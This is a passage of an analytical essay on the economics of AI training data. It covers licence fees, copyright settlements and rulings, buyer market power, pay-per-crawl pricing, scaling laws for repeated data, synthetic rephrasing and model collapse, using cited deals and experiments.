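Anthropic bought books in 2024, when there was still plenty of web text, because it considered book text better. By this formula, it should have used the web text instead. Unlike a miner who moves on to poorer ore, a developer who moves from web pages to books pays more for text that may also be worth more. If a token from a book improves the model as much as five from the web, novels at $110 are equivalent to web text at $22.

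Nobody has published a reliable figure for that ratio. Anthropic tried to work it out, but the court sealed the results. The sealing order, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists an internal document on "Valuing 1T Tokens" and a financial model that valued text from different sources. It also includes two claims from the authors' side of the lawsuit against Anthropic, that fiction improves a model's prose and that "[m]ath/science books improve coding".

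If those claims are right, the value of a token depends on what the model lacks, so no single ratio holds for every model. A model that already writes good prose would gain little from another million novels, even if the first million helped a great deal. This dependence would also explain why filtered web text has beaten curated collections in some experiments while Anthropic still found books worth buying.

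A forecaster should therefore draw a separate cost curve for each skill where possible, measuring cost per unit of improvement rather than per token. Cheap data is plentiful for general knowledge, but there may be almost none for hospital billing or the maintenance of a particular turbine, in which case the curve starts with private records or commissioned writing.

### Will developers spend $100 billion a year?

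Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), argues that the industry is already moving to more expensive sources of data. He calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" because people spent decades writing for their own reasons, and developers then got the text for free. He estimates that training-data suppliers sell about $7 billion a year, not counting what developers spend in-house, and expects spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

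Reaching $100 billion in four years means almost doubling every year. Depue supports this figure by estimating that spending could easily grow more than tenfold, but that gives only a little over $70 billion. He also reasons that developers will invest in data as they do in computing because the two are equally important. But importance doesn't determine spending, since text was just as essential in 2020, when it cost developers almost nothing.

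His argument about value is stronger. If a model can do 99% of a job, the employer still has to keep a person for the last 1%, so data that covers that 1% could save a whole salary. The value of an obscure dataset can therefore rise as models improve, and a developer could sensibly pay *Britannica* prices for it. Only data of that kind would justify such prices, because $100 billion buys only 29 trillion tokens of commissioned typing, or 1.25 trillion of professional writing at $80,000 per million. Much of the $7 billion already goes on expert-written tasks for reinforcement learning rather than on text for pretraining.

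The main argument against Depue's forecast is that better learning methods will reduce the need for data. Depue acknowledges that people can learn a subject from one textbook where a model might need hundreds. One reader of his essay points out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock, which suggests that the models' need for so much data is a design flaw rather than unavoidable. Villalobos and colleagues think methods may be improving fast enough to make up for running out of human data, although they don't know how much of past progress came from using less data. If new methods cut the data needed by 29% a year, the $100 billion in Depue's forecast would fall to $26 billion after four years, unless developers used the savings to build better models.

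Depue replies that such progress is slow and unpredictable, and that no method can teach a model what nobody has recorded. A more efficient model might master accounting from one textbook, but it still couldn't learn how a particular company closes its books each month without a record of it.

Another reader replies that companies have good reasons not to sell this knowledge, since it gives them an edge over their competitors. But they might let a model learn on the job, inside their own systems, without passing anything back to its developer. The model would then get the data it lacks without the developer having to buy it, and spending on data could stay far below $100 billion without slowing AI's progress at work.

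If Depue's projection holds, data suppliers' sales will reach about $14 billion a year by mid-2027. A forecaster would still need to know how much of that was spent on text, because a surge in spending on reinforcement-learning tasks would raise the total even if ordinary text were still almost free.

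## Read licence fees and settlements for signs of scarcity

In November 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 for each non-fiction book it used in AI training. Anthropic was buying used books that year and scanning them for perhaps $10 each. Either way the developer gets the text of one book, so most of the $5,000 must have paid for something else. A forecaster has to ask what else the buyer got before treating any licence fee as a sign that text is scarce.

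### What a fee pays for

An owner who can sell the same archive again next year has no reason to demand the rent Hotelling described. But developers running short of text would be willing to pay more for it, so fees could still include some kind of scarcity premium, mixed with up to four other payments.

| Part of the fee | What the buyer gets | How to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction cost | Clean files, or a live connection to the seller's database | It is about the same for every buyer and matches the seller's own costs |
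| Scarcity rent | Text that is becoming harder to replace | Fees rise for old archives too, and for all good text at once |
| Exclusivity | An advantage over competitors | The fee drops when a second buyer signs |
| Avoiding a lawsuit | Permission, and a promise not to sue | The fee changes soon after a court ruling |
| Fresh content | News and reviews to show users in answers | The buyer pays every year or for each use, and pays little for old articles |

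Contracts seldom list these parts separately, but a few come close. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, which compares 44 deals, cites a *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Politico* and *Business Insider*. OpenAI pays a one-off sum for training and a larger fee under an annual licence. Training therefore accounts for less than half of the total, and so must any scarcity rent on the archive. Wiley, an academic publisher, sold training access to books it had already published for a single payment of $23 million. The Wiley deal is clearer evidence because its price includes no fresh content.

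The method of pricing also narrows down where a rent could be. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 24 deals from 2020 to 2025 and found five methods:

- *Per-unit pricing* charges for each book, song or minute of video.
- *Aggregate licensing* charges a fixed fee for access to a whole archive for some period.
- *Service-based pricing* pays for work on data that already exists, such as labelling or cleaning it.
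- *Commissioning* pays people to create new data. Mercor, which recruits experts to do this for AI companies, was earning about $450 million a year.
- *Open commons*, such as Common Crawl, cost nothing and compete with everything on sale.

Under service-based pricing and commissioning, the buyer pays for labour, which is an extraction cost. Only per-unit prices and aggregate licences could contain a scarcity rent. Some of the 24 deals are not licences, such as a $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The total value of all 24 deals would therefore have little to do with the price of text.

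### Fees per million tokens

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed the largest reported deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, though part of that is credit for using OpenAI's technology, and the credit presumably costs OpenAI less than its face value. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI gets current and archived articles and may display them in answers. Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20 to $25 million a year for news, recipes and sports coverage, which it can use in its Alexa assistant and to train models.

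The table converts these fees into dollars per million tokens. The amounts of text for news and Reddit are assumptions, and doubling either amount would halve the corresponding price per token.

| Deal | Reported price | Assumed amount of text | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | 100,000 tokens a book | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | About $3,000 a book | 100,000 tokens a book | $30,000 |
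| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million for five years | 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens | $25,000 |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens | $2,000–2,500 for each year |
| Unpublished video | $1–4 a minute | 30 tokens a second | $560–2,200 |
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year for two and a half years | 25 billion posts of 50 tokens | $120 |

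Some of these conversions depend on what the buyer wanted. If Amazon was paying only for new *Times* articles, and the *Times* publishes 50,000 a year, the price is about $450,000 per million tokens instead of $2,000 to $2,500. The rate of 30 tokens a second for video comes from Villalobos and colleagues and is meant to cover the pictures as well as the speech. Counting only the spoken words, about 190 tokens a minute, gives $5,300 to $21,000 per million tokens.

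Even so, the highest price is about 400 times the lowest. Differences in quality never make the price of a barrel of oil vary that much, so these buyers can't all have been paying for the same commodity.

The HarperCollins price is the easiest to test against the theory. Developers can pay people to type new ordinary text for about $3,400 per million tokens, and this backstop caps the price of such text. The cap is $340 for a book of 100,000 tokens, so scarcity would explain at most $340 of the $5,000 price, even if ordinary text were so scarce that developers were hiring typists on a large scale. Developers were still collecting web text for a few cents per million tokens and paying most of its owners nothing.

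Bulk typing may be no substitute for an edited book, and paying a professional to write new text of that length would cost at least $8,000, so the fee might include a rent on good non-fiction in particular. But Microsoft could buy and scan used copies of most good books for $3 to $40 each. If scanning and training on them were lawful, which was still uncertain in November 2024, that option would limit the rent on any book with copies for sale.

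Reddit's $120 is the only price in the table that resembles a price for bulk text. By the last section's formula, paying that much for ordinary text would be worthwhile only if the developer's model were more than 11 times too large for the text available. Developers in 2024 were mostly training small models on extra text instead, so Google must have valued Reddit's posts for their quality, their use in search results, or the legal permission to use them.

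### How court rulings change the price

US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a doctrine called *fair use*. Whether it covers AI training affects what a licence is worth. The most a developer should pay to license a book is roughly:

F = a + qd

Here a is the cost of getting the book another way, q is the chance that a court will later find that way unlawful, and d is what the developer would then owe for each book. Suppose scanning costs $10 and the developer would owe $3,000. The licence is worth up to $910 if the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of losing in court, but only up to $160 if it thinks the chance is 5%.

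If a developer has a 30% chance of losing a copyright lawsuit, paying the $5,000 HarperCollins fee makes sense if it expects to owe about $16,600 a book when it loses. The US Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so fear of a lawsuit could explain the whole fee.

Dai and colleagues contrast two rulings on AI training that federal judges in California issued in June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, the judge held that training on purchased books was fair use but that downloading books from pirate websites was not protected. In a very similar case, another judge held that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but stressed that the authors might have won with better evidence. A developer that read both decisions would lower its estimate of q for books it had bought and scanned, and would remain unsure about pirated ones. A licence for the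 same book might now be worth $160 to a company that had scanned it and thousands to a company that had pirated it.

Anthropic then settled the claims over its pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The money covers some 500,000 books at about $3,000 each, but Anthropic had downloaded over seven million, so the settlement comes to about $210 per download. Anthropic must also delete the files, so the payment can't contain any scarcity rent. A forecaster can use it mainly to estimate d, the cost of being caught with a pirated copy.

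By contrast, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it trained a competing legal search tool on them. According to *The Rio Times*, the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision helps the owners of novels and newspapers less than it first appears to. It should mostly raise fees for text whose owner sells a product that the developer's would replace. *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which could affect prices much more broadly, was still before the trial court in November.

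Owners also use lawsuits to get licensing deals. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the case with a commercial deal in May 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public-relations site. News Corp, *The New York Times*, CNN and Reddit each license their content to at least one AI company while suing another. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said in November that News Corp would try to get companies to pay and would sue those that didn't.

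All of this changed the price of text but not the amount of it. A forecaster can use the timing of price changes to separate the effects of legal risk from those of scarcity. If book fees fell after June 2025, when buying and scanning became legally safer, the earlier fees were mostly payments for permission. If fees held steady, buyers must have been paying for something else, such as clean files. Too few book fees are public to run this test yet.

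### Why scarce text can sell cheaply

Low fees don't prove that text is plentiful either, because the buyers have market power. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity account for most of the publishers' deals in Everything-PR's tracker. A 2026 episode of The Information's daily news programme, *Trump Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, included a segment on Google "playing hardball" with news publishers over licences.

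A dominant buyer can keep fees down by licensing fewer archives. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from each of ten archives, whose owners would accept minimum fees of $1 million, $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. If the developer has to offer everyone the same fee, its best offer is $5 million. Five owners sign, and the developer nets $5 million from each, or $25 million in total. Offering $6 million would bring in a sixth owner but add $1 million to the fee for each of the first five, reducing the total to $24 million. The developer therefore leaves five archives unlicensed, although four of their owners would accept less than the $10 million each archive is worth to it.

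A second AI developer can license the same archives as the first. Its arrival brings the owners a second fee, but it raises the first fee much less than a second buyer would raise the price of oil, because only one buyer can have each barrel.

Overlap between archives lowers fees further. Suppose two newspapers cover the same events, and a developer would gain $10 million from either archive but only $12 million from both. Once the developer has one archive, the other adds just $2 million. It can make this argument to both newspapers and pay each about $2 million, or about $4 million in total, for content worth $12 million to it. If the newspapers negotiated together, they could ask for up to $12 million.

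In Dai and colleagues' theory, overlap by itself doesn't make the underpayment worse, since the second archive adds little. But it affects who loses most. The AI company in the model prefers representative data, and the fee falls furthest below the efficient level for the writers least influenced by common trends. Dai and colleagues call this the *originality penalty*. It contradicts the usual economic expectation that scarce goods command a premium.

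The penalty comes from a model, and the evidence from real deals is mixed. HarperCollins's titles each cost $5,000, however original they were, which fits the theory but may only mean that a flat price was easier to administer. But developers also pay experts well, through companies such as Mercor, to write things that nobody else has written. The penalty is more plausible for bulk archives, where a buyer takes what exists, than for text that a developer orders.

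Buyers' power also weakens the usual response to scarcity, in which higher prices fund more production, as when a high oil price pays for more drilling. Only 7 of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list pay the people who created the data, so a higher fee to Reddit gives its users no direct reason to write more. *Le Monde*, one of the exceptions, passes a quarter of its AI revenue to its journalists.

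Sellers have begun to organise. *The New York Times* joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The News/Media Alliance, which represents about 2,200 publishers, arranged an optional deal for its members with Bria, an AI company that splits revenue equally with the publishers. Dai and colleagues would go further and have one intermediary negotiate for all creators and pay the most original ones according to what they contribute. If such groups succeed, fees will rise because sellers have market power, not because data is running out, just as market power once kept the price of nickel far above the cost of mining it.

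### Charging by the page

Most of these problems arise because each deal is a private bargain over a large and varied archive. *Pay-per-crawl* schemes would replace these bargains with a posted price for each page. In Cloudflare's version, when a developer's crawler requests a page, the website can respond with a price and the standard web code 402, which means "payment required". The crawler then pays or goes elsewhere. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the system was still in closed testing in September 2026.

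At one cent a page and an average of 1,750 tokens per page, a million tokens cost $5.70. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would cost $86 million if the developer paid only for the pages it kept. But a developer can't judge a page without first getting a copy. If only one page in five is good enough, it also pays for the other four, and the total rises to $430 million. That is about three times the computing cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so even a one-cent fee could change how much web text developers use.

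Competition should keep the price of an ordinary web page well below a cent, because serving one more copy costs a website almost nothing and older copies of many pages are free in Common Crawl. A website that publishes something nobody else has could charge more.

Posted prices would also help separate two parts of the fee. Lorica notes that website owners can increasingly tell crawlers that collect training data from those that serve search engines or *agents*, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. An owner could charge each kind a different price. If the price for training rose across thousands of unrelated websites while the price for search stayed level, that would be much better evidence of scarcity than a large fee to one publisher. No such price series exists yet.

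### Are fees rising?

At 10% interest, a licence fee consisting entirely of Hotelling rent would rise by about a fifth in two years and by more than 60% in five.

News Corp provides the closest thing to a repeated sale. OpenAI's deal of May 2024 works out at about $50 million a year. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Meta's deal also covers archived and new articles, for both training and its chatbot. If the first fee had been all rent, the second should have been about $60 million. The two fees are instead roughly equal, though OpenAI's figure is a minimum and Meta's is a maximum.

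Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark the OpenAI deal as exclusive and suggest that this raised its price. But News Corp also licensed its content to Apple and Meta during the deal's five-year term, so the exclusivity was either much narrower than the label implies or never existed. Media and the Machine finds that non-exclusive terms are the norm. If a price doesn't fall when a second buyer signs, it can't have included much payment for exclusivity.

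Smaller licence fees have not clearly risen. OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024. In September 2026 it signed its first two Indian newspaper groups for a reported $3 million and $5 million a year, though markets and publishers differ too much for a close comparison. Everything-PR finds a dollar figure for only about one deal in five, mostly from the largest publishers, so a small change in what companies disclose could look like a change in price.

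Sellers' total revenue is rising because more developers are buying, as one would expect with a nonrival good. People Inc., the magazine publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, had a deal with OpenAI worth at least $16 million a year. It has since added a usage-based deal with Microsoft and what one of its executives called a flat "all-you-can-eat" deal with Meta. Condé Nast, which already licensed to OpenAI and Amazon, added Meta in 2026. Reddit earned $39 million from data licensing in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and only about $15 million of that came from its $60 million-a-year deal with Google.

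#### Reddit's renewal

Reddit's contract with Google is the most important renewal to watch, because it is large and its first price is known. A pure Hotelling rent of $60 million would have grown to about $77 million over the contract's two and a half years. Talks on a new deal had begun by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* says the talks were still going on in July 2026. By then Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI, and it reportedly wanted to charge by usage.

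A fee well above $77 million would still be poor evidence that text is running out. Reddit complains that Google now answers questions on its own results page, so fewer people click through to Reddit and see its advertisements. Reddit's managers have warned of a fall of more than 10% in daily users, according to *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026). If the lost traffic costs Reddit $50 million a year, it needs $110 million from Google to be as well off as it was with $60 million and the old traffic. The extra $50 million would compensate Reddit for lost visitors, and Google would have to pay it even if the supply of text were unlimited.

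Reddit is also making its text harder to take for free. Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit planned to start testing a login-only version of the site in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from copying posts. In the licence formula, this raises *a*, the cost of getting the text another way. If copying Reddit's posts without a licence becomes impractical, Reddit can charge more for the same posts.

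#### Paying for news rather than training

Recent contracts suggest that buyers increasingly want fresh content. *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* made deals with OpenAI in 2025 that covered summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT, and the announcements did not mention training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes training as fading from the deals. In November 2026, the trade magazine *Adweek* reported that Anthropic's first news deal was for live election results from the Associated Press, though neither side has confirmed it. Buyers want live results because they are new, so such a deal is not a sign that old text is scarce.

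Some licensing negotiations still cover training. In June 2026 Google was seeking broader permissions from publishers, including the right to train on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). Google may want more training text, or it may want legal protection for training it would do anyway. A forecaster can't tell which from the request.

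There is a good argument that fees for archives should fall. Francesco Marconi, a co-founder of the news-data company Applied XL, points out in Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals* that a company has little incentive to renew its licence for an archive it has already trained on. Wiley's $23 million was a one-time payment. Falling fees would be the reverse of Hotelling's prediction, though the argument doesn't hold where each new model needs a new licence.

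Contracts can also make fees rise together for reasons unrelated to scarcity. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms with OpenAI if another publisher gets a better deal, so one generous contract could raise several fees at once. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason not to offer other publishers more, since it would have to pay the Associated Press more too.

The available fees therefore show no sign of a rent growing at the rate of interest, but they are too few, and too mixed with payments for news and legal permission, to rule out a small rent. A better indicator of scarcity would be the price of permission to train on old, ordinary text, with no exclusivity and no right to show it to users. Developers with enough text should pay almost nothing for this permission. If several of them began paying $67 per million tokens, without a new court ruling or new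 barriers to copying, the last section's formula would imply that their models had grown about eight times too large for their supply of text.

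## Price synthetic data as a substitute

No developer will pay $67 per million tokens for permission to train on old web text if it can make something equally useful for $10. *Synthetic data*, training text that a model has written or rewritten, could therefore cap the price of human text, as a backstop permanently caps the price of oil. But most synthetic text is derived from the same stock it is supposed to replace, so it looks more like *enhanced oil recovery*, in which a company pumps steam or carbon dioxide into an old field to extract oil that ordinary pumping leaves behind. This makes the stock last longer, but it can't cap the price permanently because the company can never extract more oil than the field held.

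### Training on the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is another pass over the old text, which costs only computing. Muennighoff and colleagues supplied the standard formula for what those passes are worth. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted this rule:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

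U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R\*, which sets how fast repeated text loses its value, was estimated at about 15.

The indexed web holds an estimated 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. A model that makes four passes over them (R = 3) processes 400 trillion tokens and gains as much as it would from 372 trillion fresh ones. With 16 passes, it processes 1,600 trillion and gains as much as it would from 1,050 trillion fresh ones. However many passes it makes, its total gain can never exceed what it would get from 1,600 trillion fresh tokens. In one of the experiments, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model that made a single pass over 178 billion.

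The formula has a flaw, which is that extra passes never do harm. In practice, models start to memorise the training text and get worse at predicting anything else, which is known as *overfitting*. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the usual loss formula. Its simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

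The last term grows with the number of extra passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. This changes the recommended model size and number of passes. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the best choice under the 2023 formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes. Under a fuller version of the new formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text clearly better.

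Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The value then declined, and repeated tokens were worth half a fresh token on average after this many passes:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. At the classic 20 tokens per parameter, R_c is about 5.5 passes, which makes 100 trillion distinct tokens worth about 325 trillion. This is close to the threefold gain from repetition included in the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. R_c is higher for overtrained models, at about ten passes for 300 tokens per parameter.

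In Chai and Xiong's experiments, adding computing beyond roughly this point makes the model worse, whether the computing goes into a larger model or more passes over the text. That would be a hard limit, but where it falls depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on computing. They strengthened *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorising, up to 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called *ensembling*. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best performance the combined method could reach. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the gain from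 ensembling.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed that better-tuned settings and ensembling can make more computation useful on a fixed amount of text. With 100 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' recipe did best at about 10¹⁹ operations and then got worse. With both changes, the loss was lower at 10¹⁹ operations and lower again at 10²⁰.

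If a fivefold gain held at full scale, it would delay full use of the stock by two and a half years at the higher growth rate estimated earlier (1.9 times a year) and by four years at the lower one (1.5 times a year). Kim and colleagues predict from their fits that the gain persists with more text. But that is a very long extrapolation from 200 million tokens, which is one part in 75,000 of Llama 3's training set.

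### Four ways to make text

- *Rephrasing* starts from a web page. The developer asks a model to rewrite it, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, and then trains on both versions. The facts come from the page.
- *Writing from seeds* starts from a topic, a keyword or an outline. The model writes a textbook chapter or a story from what it already knows, so mistakes are harder to catch.
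- *Distillation* uses text from a stronger model to train a weaker one. The knowledge comes from the stronger model's training data, which is like buying oil from a neighbour's field. It can't help whoever owns the strongest model.
- *Checked problems* come with a test. A model writes a problem and several solutions, a program runs the code or compares the answers, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. This works mainly in mathematics and programming, where the same tests can also drive training by trial and error.

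The methods overlap, because a rewriter stronger than the model in training also passes on some of its own knowledge. Even the wholly synthetic training text described in *It's All Training* (2026) depended on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the examples for training the helper models.

Rephrasing has become the main way to make synthetic data for pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using it substantially or seeing real gains from it. Rephrasing is one way to get more from a training set as small as Kimi K2's. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI has since made over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining a single family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The 8 trillion total is more than half the size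 of Llama 3's training set.

### What the experiments found

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the largest controlled comparison. It covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks generated from seeds were worse. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

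Neither number applies directly to a shortage of human text. The comparison used unfiltered web text, so ordinary filtering might have produced part of the speed-up. Human text was also plentiful, so 30% is the best synthetic share for a developer that can get as much of either kind as it wants. When human text is scarce, the best synthetic share can be much higher.

DatologyAI ran a test designed to imitate the data wall, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion training tokens in every case:

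| Training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion human tokens, plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| 20 billion distinct human tokens | 46.2% |
| Human text, plus DatologyAI's rephrased text | 50.4% |

Training on rephrased text worked better than training on the human text it was supposed to replace, which should not happen if rephrasing is only a form of enhanced recovery. Besides making better use of the same facts, rephrasing may have helped in two other ways. The rewriting models had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they may have added knowledge from that training. The tests also consist largely of questions, while less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, so question-and-answer text prepares a model for the format. DatologyAI found that adding more natural conversations helped only modestly,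 so format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The company sells this kind of data, so replications would be useful.

Stronger rewriters mostly don't produce better text, which suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from the rewriter's own knowledge. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but no further improvement at 70 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that small models with well-designed instructions gave the best results for their cost, and used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate 486 billion tokens.

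Two experiments from 2026 studied synthetic data when human text is scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again limited the human text to 200 million tokens, from 164,000 web documents. They had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite every document 32 times and trained a much smaller model on the results. The smaller model's loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much human text. The gain had levelled off by the 32nd version. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this multiple to 1.64, and inserting written explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

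Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, got much larger gains with a rewriter that adapts to the model being trained. Whenever the model stops improving, they retrain the rewriter to produce text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at that stage. They gave a 1.1-billion-parameter model 2.2 billion distinct tokens, a tenth of the compute-optimal amount. Repeating those tokens gave the same average accuracy on nine tests as 15.5 billion fresh tokens would have. With the rewriter, the equivalent was 57.4 billion fresh tokens, 3.7 times as many. Across all their settings, this ratio ranged from 3.4 to 8.6.

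### Can a model learn from its own writing?

A result in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, seems to rule out some of these gains. Suppose people write text Y about the world X, and a model trained only on Y writes new text Z. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. However often the model rewrites Y, the result can't contain more information about the world than Y did.

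The inequality is correct, but it limits the information in the text, not how much of that information a model has learned. A page that gives a company's revenue for two years also implies its growth rate, but a model may learn the growth rate only from a page that calculates it. Rewriting can make a great deal of implied information explicit before it reaches the limit.

Yu and Xiong tested whether the gain depended on a better outside rewriter by replacing theirs with an earlier version of the model they were training, which had 400 million parameters. The rewritten text was then worth 32.0 billion fresh tokens, compared with 34.1 billion for the outside rewriter and 6.6 billion for repetition, so most of the gain didn't depend on the outside rewriter. However, the process still used outside models to grade the rewrites and outside examples to teach the rewriter to follow instructions.

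Grading is the other way to get around the inequality, because a check can add information that the model writing the text lacked. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it writes 100 solutions, a perfect test keeps only the 20 correct ones. If the test also lets through 5% of the wrong ones, it keeps four of those, and 83% of the solutions it keeps are correct. Yu and Xiong saw a similar effect with web pages. Their untrained rewriter produced questions and answers that were faithful to the source 35% of the time, compared with 96% after training with checks. Removing the reward for faithfulness cut the value of the text from 34.1 to 13.8 billion tokens.

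The inequality limits synthetic data more when the model writes without a source page or a check. Kim and colleagues (2026) compared rephrasing with *self-distillation*, in which a model trains on text written freely by an earlier copy of itself. Self-distillation helped a single model, but ensembles of such models had an estimated loss limit of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for ordinary ensembles. Rephrasing lowered the limit by at least 0.12, though it can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

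### Model collapse

A more serious worry is that synthetic text could ruin models. For a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetition and nonsense. The researchers called this *model collapse*.

A simple example shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a thousand, and each model produces a thousand pages for the next one to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages contains the fact, in which case it is lost permanently. If it survives, it could still disappear in the next round. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

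Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't throw away the human text after each round. When they kept it and added each generation's output, the models did not collapse. In the example of the rare fact, the original page stays in the training data. They also proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows by the same amount every generation if new output replaces the old data, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, each generation adds less error because its output is a smaller share of the total, and the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

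Keeping human text in the training data does not always prevent collapse. Kang and colleagues describe a study in which a small model collapsed when just 1% of its training data was synthetic. In their own experiments, which covered a single generation of training on synthetic text, rephrased text caused no deterioration, but models trained on textbooks written from seeds showed some of the predicted damage. Yu and Xiong's results support keeping earlier synthetic text. When they kept only the latest, the value of the synthetic text fell from 34.1 to 18.3 billion tokens.

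The evidence therefore suggests that model collapse is a danger for careless developers rather than a general limit on synthetic data. A developer can avoid it by keeping its human archive and checking new text. Newly collected web text is harder to handle because nobody can reliably tell how much of it was written by humans.

### How many human tokens does a synthetic token replace?

The *substitution rate* is the number of new human tokens that one synthetic token replaces, for the same gain in model quality. Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment contains the numbers to calculate an average rate. The rewriter produced 32 versions of each of 164,000 documents, with an average length of 708 tokens:

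164,000 × 32 × 708 ≈ 3.7 billion synthetic tokens

The 3.7 billion synthetic tokens replaced 48% of 200 million human tokens, or 96 million. The rate is therefore 0.026, or one human token for every 39 synthetic ones. For the version with inserted explanations, which average 424 tokens each, the rate is 0.072, or one human token for every 14 synthetic ones. The first few rewrites of a page must do better than this average, and the last ones worse, since the gains levelled off.

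Yu and Xiong's results imply a far higher rate. Their 400-million-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens, of which 0.8 billion were the first pass over the human text. The other 47.2 billion, a mixture of synthetic text and repeats, were worth 33.3 billion fresh tokens, or 0.7 fresh tokens each. For the two larger models, the rate was slightly above 1.

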